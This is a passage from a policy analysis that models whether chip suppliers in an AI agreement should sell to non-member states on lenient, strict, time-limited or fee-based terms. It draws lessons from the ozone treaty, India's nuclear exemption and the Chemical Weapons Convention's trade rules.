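- *r* is the value of the best alternative without any terms, such as Chinese chips, smuggled chips or the ones the state already has.

Joining is worth a + b − c, conditional access is worth a − s, and going without either is worth r. The state joins if

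a + b − c > r and a + b − c > a − s.

Let a = 10, b = 1 and c = 6, so that joining is worth 5. The table shows what the state does if its alternative is poor (r = 3) or fairly good (r = 6).

| What the parties offer non-members | Poor alternative (r = 3) | Good alternative (r = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No chips | Joins (5 against 3) | Stays out, with no terms (6 against 5) |
| Chips on lenient terms (s = 2) | Buys without joining (8 against 5) | Buys without joining (8 against 6) |
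| Chips on strict terms (s = 6) | Joins (5 against 4) | Stays out, with no terms (6 against 5) |

Lenient terms therefore lead a state that would otherwise have joined the agreement to stay out, but they place at least some safeguards on a state that would never have joined.

The value of the chips appears on both sides of the second condition, so it cancels out and leaves

s > c − b.

However much a state wants chips, it will prefer membership to conditional access only if the access terms burden it by more than the treaty duties minus the members' benefits, which is 5 in the example. But a state with a good alternative will accept access terms only if their burden is less than a − r, which is 4. No single set of terms can therefore attract the second state and still leave the first a reason to join.

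### How strict the terms should be

This conflict does not depend on the particular numbers. If terms are strict enough to make joining the better choice, no state that can join with the ordinary burden will use them. They can attract only states that cannot join or for which membership is unusually burdensome. Suppose treaty duties impose a burden of 9 on a third state instead of 6, perhaps because its constitution makes ratification very difficult. Joining is then worth only 2 to it. If it has a poor alternative, worth 3, it would accept the strict terms, which are worth 4.

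The best choice for the parties depends partly on how many outside states have a good alternative. Suppose there are ten outside states, and each adds 6 units to everyone's safety if it joins and accepts restraint, or 2 if it only buys chips on lenient terms. Lenient terms would bring in all ten as buyers, for a total of 20 units. Strict terms would bring in only the states with poor alternatives, as full members. Strict terms are better if there are four such states, for a total of 24, but lenient terms are better if there are only three, since the strict total falls to 18.

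Adding up restraint like this understates the case for lenient terms if a single unsupervised state could cause a catastrophe, but overstates that case if the terms cover only security and leave training unrestricted.

The parties can't observe *r* directly, and every applicant has a reason to exaggerate it. Malaysia, for example, would gain by telling Washington that it was about to order from Huawei. The rival supplier's actual deliveries and its chips' performance in large data centers would be better evidence.

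An outside state's options for buying chips from non-members get worse each time another chip-producing state joins the agreement, and better as independent chipmakers improve. Lenient terms make most sense before the main suppliers have joined, when a refusal would only send the buyer elsewhere. Once they have joined, the same terms mostly give states a reason to stay out. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone moved toward stricter terms in 1993, when they replaced their broad provisional exemption of 1992 with a much narrower one. Parties to an AI agreement could write such a change into the first contracts, for instance by tightening the terms for new shipments once a named group of suppliers had ratified, so that buyers would know in advance.

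### Does a compliant outsider harm anyone?

The argument for equal treatment is the same one that supports the ozone clause. Cutting off an outside state makes nobody safer if that state observes the same training limits as the parties and admits the same inspectors.

Barrett's work partly supports this view. He writes that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, not against every country that stays out of a treaty. For example, he thinks it might be unfair to sanction a country that damages the environment but has no interest in protecting it. The principle applies even better to a state that has already made every cut. Barrett also warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might start a trade war.

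A state may also be able to comply with an agreement but not join it. Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009) points out that the US Senate needs 67 votes to ratify a treaty but only 60 to get an ordinary bill past a filibuster. An American government with 62 votes could therefore put every treaty duty into domestic law but not ratify the treaty. Shepherd's *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (2014) suggests that negotiators could broaden American participation in a climate agreement by borrowing from the rules on trade with non-parties in the treaties on ozone, endangered species and hazardous waste.

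The argument against equal treatment is that even a well-behaved outsider avoids some of the burdens of membership, most obviously paying for inspectors, laboratories and aid to poorer members. By 2009, according to Policy Exchange, rich countries had put more than $2.5 billion into the ozone treaty's fund, to which non-parties owed nothing.

An outsider also makes no lasting commitment. Barrett and Dannenberg note that multilateral treaties normally require at least a year's notice of withdrawal. When President Trump announced on June 1, 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, the earliest it could leave was November 4, 2020. A non-party that had followed the same policies voluntarily could have dropped them as soon as its own law allowed. This difference could be serious for chips, because a state might comply only until it had filled its data centers.

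Finally, parties must refuse to trade with states under the ban, and each party that refuses makes it harder for the remaining outsiders to stay out. A state that complies without joining does not have this duty unless the access terms include it, as the ozone clause did.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment included outsiders of this kind. When enough players had voted for the link, a player who had voted against it could still contribute and earn as much as the others. Barrett and Dannenberg call such a player a "cooperating non-member". These non-members did the group no harm in the rounds when they contributed, but they could stop at any time, while those who had voted for the link were bound for five rounds. The non-members also depended on the other players to bring the agreement into force, which would not have happened if three of the five players had preferred to cooperate as non-members.

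These objections show that holding members and non-members to the same safety standards does not quite treat them equally. Suppose that, of the 6 units the model subtracts for membership, 4 are for safeguards, 1 is for financial contributions, and 1 is for lasting commitment and trade restrictions together. A state with a poor alternative that accepts only the safeguards gets 10 − 4 = 6 from conditional access, more than the 5 it would get by joining. If it also has to pay the contributions, the two choices are equal. If it has to accept the lasting commitment and trade restrictions as well, joining is better by 1, the value of the members' benefits.

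So the case for equal treatment is strong when the access terms include all of these duties, and weak when they include only the safeguards. It is weaker still for terms like those in current US licenses, which mostly concern security. Parties could write nearly all of these duties, even a notice period, into the terms of a sale if they could enforce them.

### Time limits

A time limit lets a state have chips while it prepares to join, and then makes it choose between in and out, as Nordhaus wanted. Treat the values in the model as yearly and look ten years ahead. A state with a poor alternative gets 5 × 10 = 50 by joining at once. If lenient access lasts three years and the state then joins, it gets

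8 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 59.

The outside state still joins, but late. If it expects the parties to keep extending the deadline, it expects to get 80 and has no reason to join. The parties therefore need a rule under which access ends unless they vote to renew it.

But the state still has its chips when access ends. If they raise the value of its alternative from 3 to 6, it can refuse to join and get

8 × 3 + 6 × 7 = 66.

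A time limit on access gives a state a reason to join only if the state can't keep much computing power after the deadline. Otherwise, a state that would have joined could stay outside the agreement and keep the chips it bought. To prevent this, parties could rent out access to chips in a data center run by a company from a party state, or sell only small quantities until the state has ratified.

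### Fees

The parties could also charge outside buyers a fee. The fee would have to be worth more than 3 to make joining better than lenient access for the state with a poor alternative, but the state with a good alternative would pay at most 2 before going elsewhere. A uniform fee therefore has the same problem as strict terms, and unlike them, it does not directly improve safety.

Setting different fees for different states would solve this in theory, but the parties would charge more to the states that depended on them most. Those states would resent it, and the others would see a reason to look for a rival supplier.

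Income from fees on chip sales to outsiders could make members of an AI agreement less eager for those states to join. Washington's 25% charge on H200 sales to China went to the US Treasury, which gave the US government a financial reason to keep allowing the sales. Members could also disagree over how to divide the income. In Nordhaus's example, three regions share 300 units equally, but two of them can always agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. A new majority can overturn any other division in the same way. It would be better to spend the fees on inspecting the buyers who paid them.

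A refundable deposit would do more to encourage joining. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes refunds designed to give countries reasons to join a climate treaty, stay in it and comply. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly take a deposit from an outside state that buys chips and return it when that state ratifies. A state that broke the terms would lose its deposit, so the parties would have a remedy even if they couldn't recover the chips.

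### Smaller volumes

Parties could sell outside states fewer chips than they sell members. If the value of chips rises in proportion to their number, the state with a poor alternative prefers joining when lenient access provides less than 70% of the chips it wants. The state with a good alternative accepts the offer only if it gets more than 80%. The first chips a state buys are probably worth more to it than the last, so the limits would have to be lower in practice.

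Smaller volumes don't resolve the conflict either, but unlike a fee, they reduce the harm a dishonest buyer can do. A limit far below what frontier training requires would let an outside state run hospital software and translation services, and a state that wanted more would still have a strong reason to join.

### Benefits kept for members

Of these remedies, only making membership better attracts both states in the model. If members' benefits rise from 1 to 5, joining is worth 9, which is more than lenient access (8) or either alternative, so both states join.

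The ozone treaty combined benefits with threats. Policy Exchange explains that the treaty's fund paid developing countries' agreed extra costs, so joining left them no worse off than if there had been no treaty. Its trade ban made staying out worse than joining. Barrett considers the payments one reason the threat of the ban was fair.

Members of an AI agreement might get a vote on the rules, cheap use of advanced models, shared safety research, and access to the machines that make chips. Services, like the reserved computing capacity in O'Keefe's proposal, are safer to offer than equipment. Some benefits would be hard to limit to members. If members published their safety research, for example, it would be useful to everyone but give no state a reason to join.

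Better benefits are expensive because every member receives them, including those that would have joined anyway. Barrett is skeptical that payments alone can sustain much cooperation. He argues that the ozone fund mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with that of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. Nordhaus leaves payments between members out of his model because negotiations over who gets what can break up a coalition. A fixed formula in the treaty would reduce that risk, as would benefits that cost little to share, such as access to an AI model that a member company has already trained.

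None of these remedies makes sense for a government that is not allowed to join, such as Taiwan's. A ratification deadline would eventually cut Taiwan off for not ratifying a treaty it isn't allowed to join, and it would never get back a deposit that was refundable only on ratification. The parties could instead let such a government accept all the treaty duties, including the financial contributions and the notice period, in a separate agreement like the one Taiwan has with the IAEA. They could then sell it chips on the same terms as a member.

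## Did outsiders join treaties after they were given access?

If lenient access weakens the reason to join a treaty, outside states that get it should stay out longer than similar states without it. States that used the ozone exemptions did not appear to stay out longer, but most were already preparing to ratify. India is a harder test because it has imported uranium since 2009 without joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Chemical Weapons Convention is another test because it let non-parties buy certain chemicals for three years and then banned the sales.

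### The ban on selling to India

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 after misusing imports that suppliers had designated for peaceful purposes (Kimball 2008, *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate*). Supplier states then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which adopted a rule in 1992 requiring buyers without recognized nuclear-weapon status to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The suppliers wanted to induce more states to join the NPT, according to the World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT*, an industry account sympathetic to India.

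According to *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008), the rule cut off India, Pakistan and Israel. None of them has joined the NPT. The treaty recognizes only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India could therefore join only by disarming, but it wanted its weapons because of China and Pakistan.

The ban did hurt India. Figures the government gave Parliament show that India imported no uranium in 2007 or 2008, and ten reactors that depended on scarce domestic uranium ran at reduced power. But sixteen years of exclusion did not persuade India to accept disarmament.

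### What India promised

In 2005 India and the United States agreed to resume nuclear trade. In return, India would put 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, including those under construction, under IAEA safeguards by 2014, according to *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2006). This would raise the safeguarded share of capacity from 19% to 65%.

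Those percentages overstate what India gave up. Four of the 14 reactors were already under safeguards, and Russia was building two more on terms that required safeguards. India's new offer was the other eight, of 220 megawatts each. Their combined 1,760 megawatts is less than the two Russian reactors produce together.

India kept its existing fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume, out of the plan. It also reserved the sole right to decide which future reactors were civilian. The government assured Parliament that India would "not be constrained in any way in building future nuclear facilities". An equivalent deal for chips would let an outside state choose which of its data centers inspectors could enter.

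The NSG adopted an exemption for India by consensus on September 6, 2008. The text, in IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, takes note of seven steps that India had taken or promised:

- separating its civilian nuclear facilities and declaring them to the IAEA,
- negotiating a safeguards agreement for them,
- accepting an Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's access to information,
- refusing to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it,
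- running an effective export control system,
- following the NSG's own guidelines, and
- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and supporting a treaty to end production of material for weapons.

In return, NSG members could sell India reactors, fuel and technology for its safeguarded civilian facilities.

Squassoni calls this a clean exemption on its face. The members did not require India to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests or to stop making material for weapons. If India tested again, they would consult, but trade would not stop automatically. US law required American trade to end after a test unless the president waived the requirement, so American companies might have had to leave while French and Russian companies stayed. Members of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty if several sold chips to the same outside state and each set its own penalties.

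India has kept the main promises. The *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* entered into force in May 2009. The Additional Protocol took effect in 2014, and all 14 reactors were under safeguards by the end of that year. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

### What India bought

India imported 18,842.6 tonnes of uranium between the financial years 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Electricity from imported uranium rose from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25. Part of the increase came from new reactors and from older ones that India had moved to the civilian side of its nuclear programme.

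India has arranged to import more uranium. In March 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to supply it with nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate from 2027 to 2035, for about C$2.6 billion. World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026) reports that Australia, which had refused to sell to India in 2008, completed the arrangements for exports in July. Kazakhstan signed another contract in November, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Signs New Uranium Supply Contracts With India and China* (2026). Australia's long delay shows that a supplier could keep stricter rules than the NSG's. The delay had little effect on India, because Kazakhstan, Canada, Russia and France were already selling to it.

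India remains outside the NPT, and eight of its power reactors are still outside IAEA safeguards, according to the Indian defense think tank CAPSS (2026). Those eight run on domestic uranium, while the safeguarded heavy-water reactors use imported uranium, as a minister explained in World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates*. Inspectors can therefore confirm that no foreign fuel has reached the military side, but the imports still help that side by leaving more of India's own uranium for the unsafeguarded reactors. How much of that uranium has gone into weapons is not public. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and was adding to them, according to ThePrint's *Small spike in India nuclear stockpile* (2026).

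Chips could have the same effect. Suppose an outside state owned 50,000 Huawei chips that its banks and hospitals were using. If it bought 50,000 American chips to replace them, it could move the Huawei chips to a forbidden training run, even if the American chips were perfectly supervised.

The United States also promised to support a fuel reserve to guard against supply cut-offs over the lifetime of India's reactors, and India now keeps a reserve. This reassured India, which had lost its suppliers once before, but it also reduced the suppliers' leverage.

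### Pakistan and China

Pakistan wanted an exemption like India's and did not get one, but it did get more reactors from China. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it told the other members that it would supply Pakistan with no reactors beyond the first two at the Chashma site, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security. By 2010 it was preparing to sell two more. Hibbs (2010) argued in *The Breach* that India's exemption had made this possible, because China could have blocked the exemption in 2008 but gave way to American pressure, and could now expect the United States to give way in turn.

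All six of Pakistan's operable reactors are Chinese, and a seventh is under construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*. That makes seven, five more than China had told the group to expect.

China might have sold Pakistan the reactors anyway. The two countries had cooperated on nuclear technology for decades, partly because both saw India as a rival. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China claimed that an agreement from before it joined the NSG permitted the later sales. Pakistani officials also described China's financing as extremely generous, so the reactors may have amounted to a gift. The timing still supports Hibbs, who notes that Pakistan had asked for the third and fourth reactors after 2004, but China acted only once other countries were about to sell to India.

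Another drawback of the exemption was that Pakistan cited it as a reason to block negotiations on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons. The NSG had given India credit for seven steps, including its readiness to work for that treaty.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group wrote its exemption for India by name, so there were no general criteria for Pakistan to meet. An AI agreement that made an exception for one supplier's partner would have trouble refusing another's. A published test open to any outside state, like the one in the ozone treaty, would at least give the parties grounds to refuse states that failed it.

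### Whether the exemption helped or harmed the NPT

The favorable view of the deal is that India was not going to join the NPT, so the alternative to partial safeguards was fewer safeguards. Pacific Forum (2019), a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, calls India's stronger export controls and related steps a "net gain for nonproliferation", whatever one thinks of the deal. It considers asking India to sign the NPT a dead end, because India will not dismantle its weapons and the treaty can't admit India as a nuclear-weapon state.

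The main criticism of the India deal is that it was unfair to other countries. Most NPT members had given up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, partly in return for nuclear trade, which India got while keeping its weapons. Hibbs reports that NPT members called the deal a dangerous precedent at their 2010 review conference. He thinks the suppliers asked too little of India, and that requiring it to sign the test-ban treaty would have greatly reduced the resentment.

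Both judgments are partly right. Eight more reactors came under inspection, which is a real but modest gain. Evidence that the exemption hurt membership is harder to find. The World Nuclear Association counts 191 NPT members today, so there were hardly any states left for the exemption to discourage from joining. Israel and Pakistan are still outside the treaty, but both would have to disarm to join.

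This limits what the case can show about an AI agreement, which would start with most states undecided. An exemption granted in the agreement's second year could affect far more states' decisions about joining than one granted 38 years after the NPT took effect.

After it was given access, India was still willing to join groups that let it keep its nuclear weapons. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined the three multilateral export control regimes other than the NSG. The UAE was still outside all three when it got its favored status for chips. India also applied to join the NSG in 2016. Kimball reported in *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* that China argued the group should first agree on an approach to all states outside the NPT, and that members reached no consensus. India was still trying to join in January 2026, according to CAPSS.

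### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on April 29, 1997. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, and each schedule has a different rule for sales to non-parties.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Almost none, apart from research | Banned from the start |
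| 2 | Thiodiglycol, from which mustard gas can be made | Inks and dyes | Allowed with a certificate until April 29, 2000, then banned |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas | Plastics | Allowed with a certificate |

The buyer's government issues the certificate. Under the treaty text, reproduced by Acts Online, the certificate must state that the buyer will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. It must also give the types and quantities, the intended uses, and the users' names and addresses. These are security terms, and they do not require the non-party to give up its own chemical weapons.

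After five years, the parties had to consider whether Schedule 3 needed tougher measures, but they kept the certificates. In a decision published by the OPCW, which carries out the convention, they wrote that such measures helped promote universal adherence. This was their opinion of their own rule, and they cited no ratifications that resulted from it.

Schedule 2 is the closest precedent for chip access that ends on a fixed date. Every government had known since 1993 that its certificates would no longer be valid three years after the treaty took effect, and could use those years to ratify or to find another source.

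### What moved governments to ratify

The United States offers the best evidence that the trade rules mattered. From 2000, parties could not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties, so American companies stood to lose customers in most of the industrial world. Their main lobby, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, campaigned for ratification and warned that staying out would put about $600 million a year in exports at risk. The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, and the United States ratified it the next day, four days before it took effect.

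Even in this case, the trade rules were only one reason the United States ratified. A state that missed the start would have had no say in setting up the inspectorate, which explains the date of ratification better than a trade ban that was still three years away. The United States was also already destroying its chemical weapons under a 1985 law, so ratification required the military to give up little more. The industry's support probably made it easier for senators to vote yes, but nobody can tell how many would have voted no without it.

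India signed the convention in January 1993 and ratified it in September 1996, before any of the trade rules applied. Pakistan followed in October 1997, when it could still have bought Schedule 2 chemicals on certificates for another two and a half years. They joined despite their rivalry with each other, so that rivalry alone can't explain why they stayed out of the NPT. The terms of the two treaties also differ. The convention requires every party to destroy its chemical weapons, whereas the NPT lets five states keep nuclear ones. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), the Indian law that put the convention into effect, calls it "universal, multilateral and non-discriminatory".

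The dates when other states joined are at best weak evidence that the Schedule 2 ban influenced them. Colombia and Malaysia ratified in April 2000, in the last weeks before the ban began, but both had signed in 1993, and ratification often takes years. The UAE ratified that November, after the ban had begun. About thirty more states joined in the six years after the OPCW adopted a plan in 2003 to recruit the remaining outsiders. Many of them had almost no chemical industry, so diplomatic attention and help with drafting laws probably mattered more to them than access to thiodiglycol.

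The ban also failed to bring some of the governments that mattered most into the convention. Egypt has never signed it, mainly because of Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Syria stayed out until 2013, when it joined under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus.

Weak enforcement may have reduced the ban's effect. According to a 2012 OPCW report, only 108 parties, or 57%, had fully written the ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties into their laws. Some of the others probably had no such chemicals to sell. A chip ban would depend on far fewer exporting states, so a gap in one country's law would be easier to spot and would matter much more.

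### Why statistics can't settle it

A statistical study could in principle separate the effect of trade rules from the other reasons states join a treaty. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses ratification dates, including those of the Montreal Protocol. In its model, governments decide in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of joining grows over time. Each new member leads others to join sooner if members benefit one another, but gives them a reason to wait if outsiders benefit from the members' efforts.

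Such a model can estimate which effect was stronger. Existing members might lead other countries to join through a trade ban, shared technology or imitation, and ratification dates alone do not show which of these mattered. Countries that are more open to trade also tend to ratify environmental treaties more readily. Since these countries have the most to lose from a trade ban, a study could easily credit the ban with ratifications that would have happened anyway.

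Measuring the effect of access is harder still, because so few states have had it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of outsiders without access join a treaty within five years, but only 60% of those with access do. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, the number of states needed in each group is about

7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78.

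A study would therefore need more than 150 outside states, half of them with access, but the world has only about 200. The ozone parties granted final exemptions to fewer than twenty states. Those states had chosen to apply, often because they already meant to join, so even a large sample would overstate how much access helps bring states in.

### What chip suppliers can take from the cases

The cases are too few and too different to show whether access delays joining, or by how much. Each ratification also had other plausible causes, such as the ozone fund's payments and affordable substitutes for CFCs.

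These cases are better evidence that exclusion does not always bring states into a treaty, and that access does not always keep them out. India stayed out of the nuclear treaty through a sixteen-year ban on nuclear exports to it, and Egypt has stayed out of the chemical treaty through a longer ban. Pakistan joined the chemical treaty while it could still buy chemicals with certificates.

A state's decision to join seems to depend more on what it would have to give up than on its access to goods. In the payoff model, India would have lost so much by joining the NPT that no realistic trade rule could have made membership the better choice. A chip supplier should therefore first consider what the AI agreement would take away from a particular buyer. A state that mostly runs other countries' models would lose little under a cap on training and might join for modest benefits. A state that saw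 its own frontier models as essential to its security would be closer to India's position, and the parties would do better to seek inspections of all its chips than to wait for it to join.

Selling chips to a state before it joins is riskier than selling it uranium, because the chips can give it more to lose by joining. The fuel that India bought for its power stations did not greatly change what it would lose by disarming. But a state that buys 100,000 advanced chips can build up an AI industry and include it in its military plans, and the engineers, investors and military planners involved will object to a treaty that limits training. A state that would have given up little by joining in the first year might have too much to lose by the fifth. The parties can reduce this risk by making the buyer accept the agreement's training limits before the first shipment.
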